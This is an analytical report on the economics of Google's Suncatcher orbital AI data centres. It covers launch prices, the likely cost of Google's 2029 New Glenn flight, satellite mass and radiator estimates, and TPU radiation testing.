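Google bases its learning curve on prices and its Starship estimate on costs, and prices and costs can diverge for years. SpaceX's filing cites a NASA estimate of about $2,700 per kilogram for the first version of Falcon 9 in 2010. The Next Web puts today's price to commercial customers at $2,700 to $3,000. That is a lower price after inflation, but the list price reflects little of what SpaceX has saved since 2010 by learning to land and reuse its boosters.

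Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) reports that the agency's inflation-adjusted launch costs rose by an average of 2.82 percent a year from 1996 to 2024, a rate that would more than double them over that period. The researcher blames weak competition and NASA's need to launch its missions even when prices are high, which let launch companies keep their savings instead of lowering prices. Google would have more bargaining power, because it can delay an orbital data center or build on the ground instead.

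SpaceX also has to recover what it has spent developing Starship, which is more than $15 billion according to The Next Web. That would add about $40 per kilogram if spread over 370,000 tonnes, or about $145 if spread over the 104,000 tonnes in Google's $300 case. Google's Starship estimate covers vehicles, refurbishment, failures and fuel, so a 75 percent margin would have to pay for development and all other costs.

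Outsiders can't yet check that margin. In *SpaceX IPO*, the consultancy Analysys Mason concludes that the company's filing leaves unresolved key questions about the cost structure of its launch business.

### Who would fill the rockets

Both methods assume that Starship will have enough cargo to launch. The learning curve requires 370,000 tonnes, and a reusable rocket saves money only if it flies often. Terzi and Nicoli's central scenario assumes that worldwide launch capacity grows by 13.3 percent a year and reaches 9,100 tonnes a year by 2030, which implies about 4,900 tonnes in 2025. If that growth continued, all the world's rockets could launch about 104,000 tonnes in the ten years to 2035, the same amount that Google's $300 case requires from SpaceX alone.

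The mass launched each year has grown faster than that since 2020, by 31 percent a year. Another decade at that pace would bring the world's total to about 290,000 tonnes, short of the 370,000 that SpaceX would need. Google's projection of $200 by 2035 therefore requires launch to grow faster than it has during the Starlink boom.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX build large satellite networks. They suggest orbital AI as one source of demand for launches. The argument is therefore partly circular, because orbital computing needs cheap launch to be affordable, but launch might become cheap only if companies first buy a great deal of orbital computing.

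*The $200/kg Threshold* estimates that an orbital data center would weigh about 41 tonnes for each megawatt delivered to its computers. If orbital computing supplied all 370,000 tonnes, companies would have put about 9 gigawatts of it in space before the launch price reached $200. On Google's curve, customers would by then have spent about $108 billion on launch, $34 billion more than if every kilogram had cost $200. Someone would have to pay the extra $34 billion while ground electricity was still cheaper.

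Circular growth of this kind can work. Solar panels became cheap because a series of customers, first for satellites and later for roofs, each had a reason to buy at the current price, even when it was high. The cost of panels fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production for more than 40 years. Launch already has one such customer in Starlink. SpaceX plans to use Starship to launch its next generation of Starlink satellites, up to 60 per flight, whatever happens to orbital computing.

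SpaceX also plans to start launching its own AI satellites as early as 2028 and says it could eventually operate millions of them. Those launches could supply the mass that Google's curve requires without any help from Google. But SpaceX would then be both a competitor and a possible supplier to Google, and it would benefit from low launch costs even if it kept prices high for everyone else. Terzi and Nicoli point out that SpaceX already carries about 75 percent of the world's payload, and that a company in this position has a strong incentive to charge more. Higher prices would reduce how much customers launch, which would slow the fall in costs.

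SpaceX's AI satellites depend on Starship too. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its plans for orbital computing would suffer if Starship failed to fly often enough, carry enough or achieve reuse. A long delay to Starship would therefore also delay one of the largest sources of demand that could lower its launch costs.

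## What launches sell for, and what the New Glenn flight might cost

No launch company offers a price close to $200 per kilogram today, and several prices went up in 2026. The lowest figure analysts still quote is $1,520 per kilogram, for a full Falcon Heavy at $97 million. SpaceX published that price in 2022 and has since withdrawn it, according to *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026), a market analysis by the investment fund Nexithon Technologies.

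Most commercial customers have used Falcon 9 instead. *The $200/kg Threshold* reports that SpaceX's latest public price sheet lists a standard flight at $69.75 million and a maximum load of 22 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Wall (2026), in *'There's tremendous demand'*, puts the price in November 2026 at $74 million. Dividing those prices by the maximum load gives $3,170 to $3,360 per kilogram. Few customers pay so little per kilogram, because Falcon 9 can lift 22 tonnes only if SpaceX discards the booster. On an ordinary flight the booster keeps some fuel for landing, so the rocket carries less.

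Owners of small satellites buy rideshare space. SpaceX charges $350,000 for the first 50 kilograms to sun-synchronous orbit and $7,000 for each kilogram after that, so the advertised price of launching a 200-kilogram satellite is $1.4 million. The release mechanism, preparation and insurance are extra. Nexithon Technologies cites a rule of thumb that the full cost of launching a small satellite is 1.5 to 2 times the advertised price.

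Rocket Lab, which flies the small Electron rocket, announced on 9 November 2026 that it had raised the price of its larger Neutron from $55 million to $70 million. Neutron should carry 13 tonnes to low Earth orbit with its booster recovered. At the new price, that is about $5,400 per kilogram. Neutron has never flown, and its first launch is due in 2027. Rocket Lab signed contracts for eight Neutron launches between July and September, worth about $515 million in total, which is what three launches at the old price and five at the new one would come to. The first 16 launches have sold out, and new customers must wait until the 2030s.

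| What the customer buys | Price | Maximum load (kg) | Dollars per kilogram | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy, whole rocket | $97 million | 63,800 | 1,520 | List price withdrawn |
| Falcon 9, whole rocket | $74 million | 22,000 | 3,360 | Almost impossible to book |
| Neutron, whole rocket | $70 million | 13,000 | 5,400 | First flight due in 2027, new bookings for the 2030s |
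| Falcon 9 rideshare | $350,000 | 50 | 7,000 | No reservations beyond about the end of 2028 |
| Electron, whole rocket | $8.5 million (2025 average) | 300 | 28,000 | In service |

Of the prices in the table, only the rideshare price includes delivery to a sun-synchronous orbit, the kind Suncatcher needs. It is 35 times Google's $200 threshold. Even the withdrawn Falcon Heavy price, which is for an orbit that is easier to reach, is more than seven times the threshold.

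### Why prices are rising while projected costs fall

Falcon 9's list price was $62 million in 2020 and has risen since. In 2023 SpaceX also cut the maximum load it advertises from 22.8 tonnes to 22. Together, these changes have raised the price per kilogram by about 24 percent in six years, roughly in line with US inflation. SpaceX kept reusing its boosters over that period, so its own costs have probably fallen, but it has passed little of the saving on to customers.

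Smaller customers have done worse. SpaceX's rideshare price rose from $5,000 per kilogram in 2019 to $7,000 for flights in 2026, and will be $7,500 in 2027. Rocket Lab earned an average of $8.5 million per Electron flight in 2025, up from $6.7 million three years earlier, according to Nexithon Technologies.

A company's costs determine the lowest price it can afford to charge, but the price it can get depends on its customers' alternatives, which are few in late 2026. Foust (2026), in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*, reported from an industry conference in Paris in September that demand for launches exceeded supply. New Glenn and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket were out of service, and several new rockets were late.

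SpaceX is also winding down Falcon 9, which flew roughly as many orbital missions in 2025 as all other rockets combined, according to Wall. Executives at the conference said privately that customers could no longer buy a Falcon 9 for a commercial mission, whether a shared flight or a whole rocket. SpaceX has made no formal announcement, but it said in its May 2026 prospectus that it expected to fly Falcon 9 less often over time and to keep it for work such as carrying NASA crews and national security satellites.

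Starship is supposed to take over, but SpaceX will need many of the early flights for its Starlink satellites, its planned Starmind AI satellites, and NASA's Moon program. The first Starships will also release satellites through a slot that suits SpaceX's flat satellites but not most others. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, though Foust reports that nobody knows how available it will be.

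SpaceX's own demand can keep prices up even if Starship becomes very cheap to fly. Suppose a flight costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram, as Google's team estimates for a vehicle that flies ten times, and SpaceX could earn $500 per kilogram by filling the rocket with its own satellites. As long as rockets were scarce, SpaceX would have no reason to sell that capacity to Google for less than $500 per kilogram. The price would start to fall toward SpaceX's cost only when SpaceX had flights to spare or a competitor offered something similar.

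Launch companies do not expect that kind of competition soon. Several of SpaceX's rivals want a new pricing model for the industry, Russell reported in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (2026). Rocket makers also doubt that new competitors will make prices collapse, according to Aviation Week's *New Calculus Emerges For Space Launch Economics* (2026).

They have an obvious interest in saying so, but price per kilogram does leave out much of what customers pay for. An Electron customer pays about nine times as much per kilogram as the buyer of a full Falcon 9, and in return gets a launch to the orbit it wants on the date it needs. Google's 2029 booking is similar, since Google needs a particular orbit and has reserved the whole rocket.

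Shortages tend to end when high prices attract new suppliers. Rocket Lab's founder, Peter Beck, said the company had refused to offer early discounts because it expected to launch into a market with "extreme demand at full price or higher". Blue Origin aims to fly a larger version of New Glenn more than 100 times a year. Even at the current version's capacity of 45 tonnes, 100 flights would carry 4,500 tonnes, compared with the roughly 4,900 tonnes that all the world's rockets could carry in 2025, according to Terzi and Nicoli.

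The 2026 price rises are therefore compatible with Google's projection for the mid-2030s, but they are evidence against any forecast that assumes launch companies immediately pass each saving on to customers.

### Starship's flight record

SpaceX had flown Starship 15 times by mid-November 2026. The fourteenth flight, which SpaceX had planned for as early as 28 September, was the first orbital one. In *A New Era for Space Launch?*, Dominik (2026) counted 14 launches by 26 October, only one of which had put payloads into orbit. On the twelfth flight, Starship had released 20 dummy satellites and two modified Starlinks on a path that brought them straight back to Earth, and SpaceX continued those tests on the thirteenth, on 24 July.

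Starship's fifteenth flight began on 13 November. It released 26 Starlink satellites and circled Earth 14 times, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). After 22.5 hours, the 52-meter upper stage descended to its launch tower in Texas, where two mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had used the arms to catch boosters three times before, according to Boyle's *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026). The booster on this flight exploded over the Gulf of Mexico soon after launch.

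The catch is important because the upper stage, which returns at orbital speed, is the harder stage to recover. SpaceX officials said the catch demonstrated Starship's full reusability. Although SpaceX has caught each stage, it has not yet recovered both from one flight.

After recovering an upper stage, SpaceX still has to inspect it, repair it and fly it again, and how much reuse saves will depend on the cost of that work. Google estimates that most of the savings come from flying each vehicle ten times, but by mid-November SpaceX had recovered only one upper stage.

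Cheap commercial service would need more than a second flight of the same vehicle:

- **Frequent flights.** The thirteenth, fourteenth and fifteenth flights took place over 16 weeks, an average of one every eight weeks. Google's $200 projection needs an average of one every two days for ten years.
- **Full loads.** The 26 satellites on the fifteenth flight are fewer than half of the 60 that SpaceX eventually plans to launch at a time.
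- **Something for customers to buy.** SpaceX has not published a price for Starship, and the satellites it has put into orbit so far were its own.

Starship's progress in the fall of 2026 makes Google's projection more credible than it was in the summer, when the rocket had yet to reach orbit, but outsiders can learn almost nothing about price from it.

### New Glenn's capacity and record

New Glenn is a more conventional rocket. Blue Origin recovers the first stage and builds a new upper stage for each flight. The current version is called 7x2, after the seven engines on its first stage and the two on its second.

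New Glenn's capacity to Suncatcher's orbit can be estimated from the two loads that Blue Origin publishes, 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit and more than 13 to geostationary transfer orbit. To reach a sun-synchronous orbit 650 kilometers high, a rocket has to supply about 0.7 kilometers per second more speed than for the easiest low orbit. For geostationary transfer orbit it has to supply about 2.5. The extra speed reduces the mass that the upper stage can deliver, which includes the empty stage as well as the satellites:

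(payload + empty stage in low orbit) ÷ (payload + empty stage in the harder orbit) = e^(extra speed ÷ exhaust speed)

A hydrogen-fueled upper stage expels its exhaust at about 4.4 kilometers per second. With that value, Blue Origin's two published loads imply that the empty stage weighs roughly 30 tonnes. The formula then gives a payload of about 34 tonnes to Suncatcher's orbit, a quarter less than the 45 tonnes usually quoted. The actual payload will depend on the launch site and on how much fuel the first stage keeps for landing.

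New Glenn has flown rarely. On its first flight, in January 2025, it reached orbit, but Blue Origin lost the booster. On its second, in November 2025, it sent two NASA spacecraft toward Mars and the booster landed on a platform in the Atlantic, according to *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Before that, only SpaceX had landed an orbital rocket's booster upright.

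Blue Origin first reused a New Glenn booster on the rocket's third flight, on 19 April 2026, and landed it again. But the rocket left its cargo, a satellite for the phone network company AST SpaceMobile, in the wrong orbit (Pashankar and Ludlow, 2026, *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*). The launchpad explosion followed in May, and New Glenn was still out of service in late September.

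Blue Origin has repeatedly overestimated how often it would fly. Its chief executive, Dave Limp, expected six to eight launches in 2025, but the company managed two. He then hoped for eight to 12 in 2026, which the explosion made impossible. The company has two more years before Google's flight, so the date is achievable, but it must first return the rocket to service and launch earlier customers' payloads.

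The planned 9x4 version will have nine engines on the first stage, four on the second and a larger nose cone. Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn program, told the Paris conference that Blue Origin had designed the 9x4 for rapid production and wanted to fly it more than 100 times a year, but he did not say when the company would reach that rate.

Throwing away the upper stage limits how cheap either version can become. At $200 per kilogram, a full load of 34 tonnes to Suncatcher's orbit would earn Blue Origin $6.8 million, which would have to cover a new upper stage with two engines, the fuel, the work on the booster and the launch crew. New Glenn in its present form is very unlikely to reach Google's threshold, however often it flies. Starship or a later rocket with two reusable stages might reach it.

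### Amazon's order for 120 launches

On 3 December 2026, two weeks after Google's booking, Amazon ordered 120 more New Glenn launches. *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026) reports that they will begin in 2029 and together have room for 5,000 satellites for Amazon Leo, the company's internet network. Fifty will use the current 7x2 version of the rocket, and 70 will use the larger 9x4. *Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a reusable 9x4 should be able to carry the equivalent of more than 70 of Amazon's first-generation satellites, and that the deal also involves a new launch pad.

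Amazon badly needs the capacity because trouble finding rockets has put its network behind schedule, and in November it lost 40 satellites when a United Launch Alliance rocket failed. Amazon had 24 firm New Glenn launches before the December order, which brings its total to 144. Blue Origin told regulators in its application to launch from Cape Canaveral that it expected up to 12 launches a year. At that rate Amazon's flights alone would take 12 years, so the order makes sense only if Blue Origin flies far more often.

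The deal could be worth more than $10 billion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026), which summarizes an Ars Technica report but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. If the figure is right, the average launch costs at least $83 million and each satellite's share is about $2 million. Dividing $83 million by the 45 tonnes that a 7x2 can lift to low orbit gives about $1,850 per kilogram. The average cost per kilogram for the whole order should be lower, because most flights will use the larger rocket.

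These numbers may not reflect what an unrelated buyer would pay, because Jeff Bezos founded both Amazon and Blue Origin and owns Blue Origin. Amazon might have accepted a higher price, or Blue Origin might have offered a lower one. In 2023, an Amazon shareholder alleged in court that Amazon had overpaid under an earlier set of launch contracts and that its board had acted in bad faith when it approved them.

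Amazon's order could eventually help Google by giving Blue Origin a reason to build rockets in quantity. But Google's flight is due in the first quarter of 2029, before Blue Origin can have flown more than a few of Amazon's new launches, so any savings from volume will come too late for that flight.

### Estimating the price of Google's flight

Google's contract price is secret, so the estimate below relies on what Amazon may be paying for the same rocket. A reasonable low figure is $83 million, the average from the December order, because Google is buying one flight rather than 120 and probably has less bargaining power.

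The high price comes from the contracts behind the 2023 lawsuit. In 2022, Amazon agreed to buy up to 83 launches from three companies, including 12 on New Glenn with an option on 15 more. The contracts were worth about $10 billion, with 45 percent going to Blue Origin, according to the encyclopedia article *Amazon Leo*. Blue Origin's share, about $4.5 billion, works out to about $167 million per launch if all 27 New Glenn launches are counted.

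This is a rough figure. If the $4.5 billion covers only the 12 firm launches, each costs $375 million, which seems too much for a rocket in roughly the same class as Falcon Heavy. If Blue Origin charges the average price across all 83 launches, the price is about $120 million, well within the range.

The load is as uncertain as the price. Google has said only that the rocket will carry several satellites. A full load to Suncatcher's orbit would be about 34 tonnes, on the estimate above. *The $200/kg Threshold* estimates 41 tonnes per megawatt of computing, so a 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh about four tonnes. Four of them would take up roughly half of the rocket's capacity.

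| Assumed price of the flight | Full load (34 tonnes) | Half load (17 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| $83 million | $2,450 per kilogram | $4,900 per kilogram |
| $167 million | $4,900 per kilogram | $9,800 per kilogram |

**On these estimates, Google will pay between $2,450 and $9,800 per kilogram, or 12 to 49 times its own $200 threshold.** If the satellites weighed only 10 tonnes in total, the range would be $8,300 to $16,700 per kilogram.

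The likely figure is nearer the middle of the table than the top left corner. Google would pay $2,450 only if it got Amazon's bulk price and the rocket was full, and there is no particular reason an experiment with several satellites would fill it.

Launching four satellites together would cost $21 million to $42 million per rack of computing, or at least $4.2 million a year over five years. On the ground, an average industrial customer with Google's efficiency would pay $930 per kilowatt a year for electricity, or about $93,000 a year for a 100-kilowatt rack. Even at the lower launch price, launching a rack would cost about 45 times as much as the electricity it replaces, not counting the cost of the satellites.

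Google can afford a total of $83 million to $167 million for the 2029 flight, which is an experiment. Similar prices would be a problem only if Google had to pay them for a working fleet.

### What one booking can reveal about future prices

The booking shows that Google is willing to pay far more than $200 per kilogram to test the technology, and that it would rather reserve a rocket now than wait for cheaper ones. Reserving now is sensible because other companies are selling launches into the 2030s.

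Google's choice of Blue Origin is limited evidence about New Glenn's price. Google may have chosen the rocket because it was cheap, or because it was the only large one available to reserve for early 2029. Falcon 9 was effectively closed to new commercial customers by September, and SpaceX had published no price for Starship and had its own satellites to launch on it.

Even if the contract became public, its price would be hard to interpret. The shortage of rockets allows Blue Origin to charge more, but its rocket has had few flights and a serious accident, so it might offer a discount to win a well-known customer. It can also afford to sell below cost for a time, since Bezos had reportedly put more than $10 billion of his own money into the company by 2023. Blue Origin also plans its own orbital data center, which gives it another reason to want Google's business, or perhaps to be wary of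 it.

A single price also wouldn't show how fast prices will fall. The price would have to drop by about a third every year to get from $2,450 per kilogram in early 2029 to $200 in early 2035. No launch company has cut its prices that steadily, though a switch to a much cheaper rocket could bring most of the drop at once. The price of a second dedicated Suncatcher flight, or the first published price for Starship, would be much better evidence.

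Contracts for flights in the 2030s are more informative than Google's booking because they show what well-informed buyers expect to pay nearer the date of Google's projection. Rocket Lab is selling Neutron launches for the 2030s at about $5,400 per kilogram. Amazon's 120 launches will probably continue well into that decade, and if the $10 billion figure is right, Amazon has agreed to pay several times Google's threshold for them. A buyer that expected launches at $200 per kilogram by 2035 would have good reason to avoid such a large commitment, so the order suggests that Amazon, one of the world's largest launch customers, is not counting on that price arriving early. But the order is weak evidence against Google's date, because Amazon had other motives: it is behind schedule, and its main alternative is a direct competitor.

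## How heavy a rack-scale satellite would be, and how long it would last

Google has not published the mass or power of the satellites it plans to launch in 2029, so outsiders have to estimate both from the equipment a rack-scale satellite would need.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack is a reasonable guide to how much power a rack-scale satellite would need. According to *The $200/kg Threshold*, the rack holds 72 AI chips, weighs about 1,580 kilograms and draws up to about 142 kilowatts. SpaceX has proposed an AI satellite that would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts, which *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes as comparable to the demand of an Nvidia rack. The estimates below assume 140 kilowatts. If Google's racks need less power, the satellite's mass and launch cost will fall roughly in proportion.

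### A mass budget for 140 kilowatts

*The $200/kg Threshold* lists the parts of a 100-megawatt orbital data center in light, middle and heavy versions. Scaling each part down to 140 kilowatts of computing gives these masses in kilograms:

| Part | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 700 | 980 | 1,550 |
| Solar arrays and power electronics | 350 | 560 | 980 |
| Batteries | 70 | 210 | 420 |
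| Radiators and cooling | 560 | 1,120 | 2,100 |
| Structure and deployment gear | 280 | 560 | 980 |
| Radiation shielding | 140 | 420 | 840 |
| Laser links and radios | 70 | 140 | 280 |
| Propulsion | 70 | 140 | 280 |
| Backup capacity and spares | 280 | 560 | 980 |
| Other systems | 70 | 140 | 280 |
| Allowance for unknowns (15, 20 and 25%) | 390 | 970 | 2,170 |
| **Total** | **2,980** | **5,800** | **10,870** |
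| Mass per kilowatt of computing | 21 | 41 | 78 |

The heavy version launches an Nvidia rack mostly unchanged, while the other two leave out the steel cabinet and air-handling equipment. All three weight estimates are probably a little low for a single satellite, because some parts that every satellite needs, such as the flight computer and steering system, don't shrink in proportion to its size.

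Turyshev calculates the mass of the solar panels and radiators from physical formulas and adds a range for everything else. For 140 kilowatts of computing, the panels would weigh about 2,370 kilograms and the radiators about 1,750. With 700 to 4,200 kilograms for the rest, the satellite would weigh 4.8 to 8.3 tonnes. Of the three versions in the table, only the middle one falls within that range.

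The two budgets allow very different masses for solar panels. Turyshev assumes that a complete array produces 100 watts per kilogram, so each kilowatt of computing needs 16.9 kilograms of panels after losses and aging. The middle version in *The $200/kg Threshold* allows only 4 kilograms, including the power electronics. To meet that limit, the array would have to produce 250 watts per kilogram even if no power were lost on the way to the computers, and more than 420 with Turyshev's losses.

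Most solar arrays that have flown produce about 30 watts per kilogram, and the best produce about 200, according to a NASA survey cited in *The $200/kg Threshold*. Developers of new roll-out arrays are aiming for 225 to 500, not counting the rest of the power system. The lower figures for solar mass therefore depend on equipment better than any in orbit. Turyshev's 100 watts per kilogram looks more attainable, since a Starlink V2 Mini produces about 49 watts per kilogram of its total mass, based on Google's estimate of its power. With Turyshev's panels, the middle version's mass would rise from 41 to 57 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, for a total of 8 tonnes.

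The bottom of Turyshev's range is also too low. It allows 5 kilograms per kilowatt for everything except panels and radiators, but the computers alone weigh that much in the light version of the other budget. For an early satellite with 140 kilowatts of computing, 6 to 8 tonnes is a more reasonable estimate than 3.

Batteries add little to either budget because of Suncatcher's dawn-dusk orbit. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite can spend 36 minutes of every 95 in Earth's shadow. Turyshev's formulas give the extra mass it would need there. The computers and their supporting equipment would draw about 175 kilowatts, so the batteries would have to supply 104 kilowatt-hours on each pass through the shadow. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, with 64 percent of the capacity usable at the end of the satellite's life, the batteries would weigh about 800 kilograms, and the satellite would need 1.3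 tonnes of extra panels to recharge them.

Five years in such an orbit means about 27,000 charging cycles. If the operator drained the batteries by only 30 percent each cycle to make them last, the satellite would need more than 2 tonnes of them. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this cycling, although at 650 kilometers the satellite would still spend up to about 20 minutes per orbit in shadow around one solstice each year. The satellite could carry roughly 450 kilograms of batteries to keep the chips running through those periods, or Google could pause the chips.

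### Sizing the radiators

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Air or water carries that heat away on the ground, but a satellite can lose it only by radiating infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Heat is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good radiator coating reaches about 0.9, so at 350 kelvin (77°C) each square meter radiates:

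0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴ = 766 watts

A real radiator gets rid of less heat than this, because it absorbs some warmth from the Sun and Earth and other parts of the satellite block its view of space. *The $200/kg Threshold* uses 65 percent of the ideal figure, or about 498 watts per square meter. At that rate, getting rid of 140 kilowatts takes 281 square meters of radiator, slightly more than the area of a tennis court. At 4 kilograms per square meter, the radiators weigh about 1.1 tonnes.

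Turyshev arrives at almost the same output, about 501 watts per square meter, by subtracting 15 percent for blocked views and then 150 watts for absorbed heat. The radiators are heavier in this estimate because Turyshev assumes 5 kilograms per square meter rather than 4 and includes heat from pumps, radios and other equipment, which brings the total heat to 175 kilowatts and the radiator area to 350 square meters.

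Both figures are for radiating surface, so a panel that radiates from both faces could be half the size. Because the temperature is raised to the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. The table applies the 65 percent allowance and 4 kilograms per square meter throughout:

| Radiator temperature | Ideal output (watts per square meter) | Area for 140 kW (square meters) | Mass (tonnes) |
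|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 | 521 | 2.1 |
| 320 K (47°C) | 535 | 403 | 1.6 |
| 350 K (77°C) | 766 | 281 | 1.1 |
| 400 K (127°C) | 1,306 | 165 | 0.7 |

In Turyshev's calculation, raising the radiator's temperature from 350 to 400 kelvin cuts its area by 48 percent, compared with 41 percent in the table. The reduction is larger because the radiator absorbs the same 150 watts per square meter at either temperature.

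The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so a chip has to be hotter than the radiator that cools it. Forethought reports that modern AI chips slow themselves down at about 83 to 85°C, and that liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25°C cooler than the chip. It puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C.

Turyshev's main case and the middle version in *The $200/kg Threshold* both assume radiators at 77°C. If the radiators can run no hotter than 40 to 60°C, they need 22 to 56 percent more area. The light version assumes 127°C, which would require either chips that tolerate far more heat or a heat pump, a machine that moves heat from a cooler place to a hotter one. Forethought concluded that the drawbacks of heat pumps would probably outweigh their benefits.

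Forethought is nevertheless more optimistic about the weight. It estimates that thin carbon-fiber panels radiating from both sides could shed about 175 watts per kilogram at 20 to 40°C, so radiators for 140 kilowatts would weigh 800 kilograms. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and at that rate the satellite would need almost 11 tonnes of radiators. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite radiators suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, close to Turyshev's 100, but nobody has flown radiators that light at this size.

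Small meteoroids and debris can puncture the radiator, and the expected number of punctures rises in proportion to its area. If all the coolant ran through one loop, a leak could disable the whole satellite. Designers can divide the radiator into sections and use valves to isolate any that leak, but the extra pipes and valves add to the satellite's mass. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would prefer passive cooling with heat pipes, sealed tubes that move heat without a pump. Beals (2026) writes in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* that Google is designing cooling systems for its chips.

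### The launch bill for one rack

Multiplying the three masses by three launch prices gives the cost of putting one 140-kilowatt satellite into orbit. The figures in parentheses are launched power prices, in dollars per kilowatt of computing per year, assuming the satellite works for five years.

| Version | Mass per kilowatt of computing (kg) | Launch at $200/kg | Launch at $1,000/kg | Launch at $3,000/kg |
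|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 21 | $0.6 million ($850) | $3.0 million ($4,260) | $8.9 million ($12,770) |
| Middle | 41 | $1.2 million ($1,660) | $5.8 million ($8,280) | $17.4 million ($24,840) |
| Heavy | 78 | $2.2 million ($3,110) | $10.9 million ($15,530) | $32.6 million ($46,580) |

On the ground, electricity for the same computers would cost about $130,000 a year, or $650,000 over five years, at the average US industrial price and Google's efficiency. Of the nine combinations, only the light satellite launched at $200 per kilogram costs less than $650,000.

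Launch alone would match the electricity bill at about $219 per kilogram for the light version, $112 for the middle one and $60 for the heavy one. Google's $200 threshold therefore holds only for a satellite about as light as the lightest design. None of these is a full-cost break-even price.

Launching one middle-weight satellite would cost $14 million to $57 million at the $2,450 to $9,800 per kilogram estimated for the 2029 flight. New Glenn could carry an estimated 34 tonnes to Suncatcher's orbit, enough for 11 light satellites, five middle-weight ones or three heavy ones, if they fit inside the nose cone.

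### Google's radiation test

All the yearly figures above assume that a satellite works for five years, and radiation is one of the main threats to that. It gradually damages chips by building up electric charge in their insulating layers. A single particle can also flip a bit in memory or logic, which may corrupt a calculation or crash a computer without doing permanent damage.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects on Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU. They used a particle accelerator at the University of California, Davis, to fire protons at working chips and their host server. As the dose accumulated, they ran memory tests, calculation tests and a complete AI model.

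Google expects a chip in Suncatcher's orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over five years. The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. Google gave a single chip the maximum dose of 15,000 rad, 20 times the five-year dose, and the other tests kept running correctly up to that level. No chip failed permanently from accumulated radiation.

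The margin depends on the shielding. Turyshev cites a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years in a similar orbit behind 3.5 millimeters of aluminum. With that protection, a chip would take about two years to reach the dose at which the memory showed irregularities. The mass budget has room for thicker shielding. An aluminum box around the computers, with 10 square meters of surface and walls 10 millimeters thick, would weigh about 270 kilograms, and the middle version of the budget allows 420 kilograms for shielding.

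The beam also delivered radiation much faster than a satellite would receive it in orbit. At its highest setting, it delivered 1,000 rad in a minute, which is more than the expected five-year dose. A test that quick can't reproduce slow aging, or the combined effect of radiation and years of heating and cooling. The beam also contained only protons, whereas radiation in orbit includes heavier particles from outside the solar system.

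Bit flips are likely to be a more frequent problem than permanent damage. When running a typical AI model, the chip made about one silent error (a wrong result with no warning) for every 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, each chip would make about nine such errors a year. Google estimates this as roughly one per 3 million inferences (answers from a trained model), assuming one inference a second, and considers that rate probably acceptable for inference.

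Training a model is harder, because many chips work on one calculation and an error can spread. A satellite with 72 chips, as many as an Nvidia rack holds, would have one or two silent errors a day. A training job spread across 81 such satellites, the number in Google's example cluster, would have one about every ten minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

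Google's team recorded one detectable but uncorrectable memory error for every 44 rad, which would mean about 3.4 per chip per year in orbit. Forethought expected only 0.01 to 0.1 per chip per year and concluded that bit flips would probably not be a problem. At Google's rate, these errors would stop the 81-satellite job more than twice an hour. If the job saved its progress every ten minutes, each stop would lose five minutes of work on average, which adds up to about 19 percent of computing time. Saving more often would reduce this loss but increase the time spent saving.

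### What the October 2026 prototype has shown

Google has now run its TPUs in orbit as well as in the laboratory. Its prototype satellite, launched on 1 October with four of the chips, ran Google's Gemma 4 language model and sent back a haiku, as Stanciuc reported in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google's Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (2026) reports that Google received the poem while the satellite was passing over Svalbard, in Arctic Norway. Beals called it the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. Another company, Starcloud, had run an earlier Gemma model on an Nvidia chip in orbit in 2025.

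The result shows that the chips survived the launch, which can subject a spacecraft to intense vibration and up to ten times the force of gravity, according to Rojas. It also shows that the power supply, computers and radio can work together well enough to answer a request from the ground. EconoTimes reported that the thermal and radiation checks were still to come.

Google's prototype satellite is far too small to test the cooling of a full rack. Its panels supply at most about 1 kilowatt, and its TPUs can run for only about 20 minutes before they must shut down while the satellite recharges, according to 杨 (2026), *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句*, a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. During a short run, a satellite's body can absorb heat and release it later, but a rack-scale satellite would have to shed 140 times as much heat continuously.

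Heat has already limited computing on other satellites. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, found that temperature and available energy limited how much computing power BUPT-1, a small research satellite, could use. In another of their tests in orbit, heat interrupted a running AI model. A satellite's average computing power over a day can therefore be lower than its rating.

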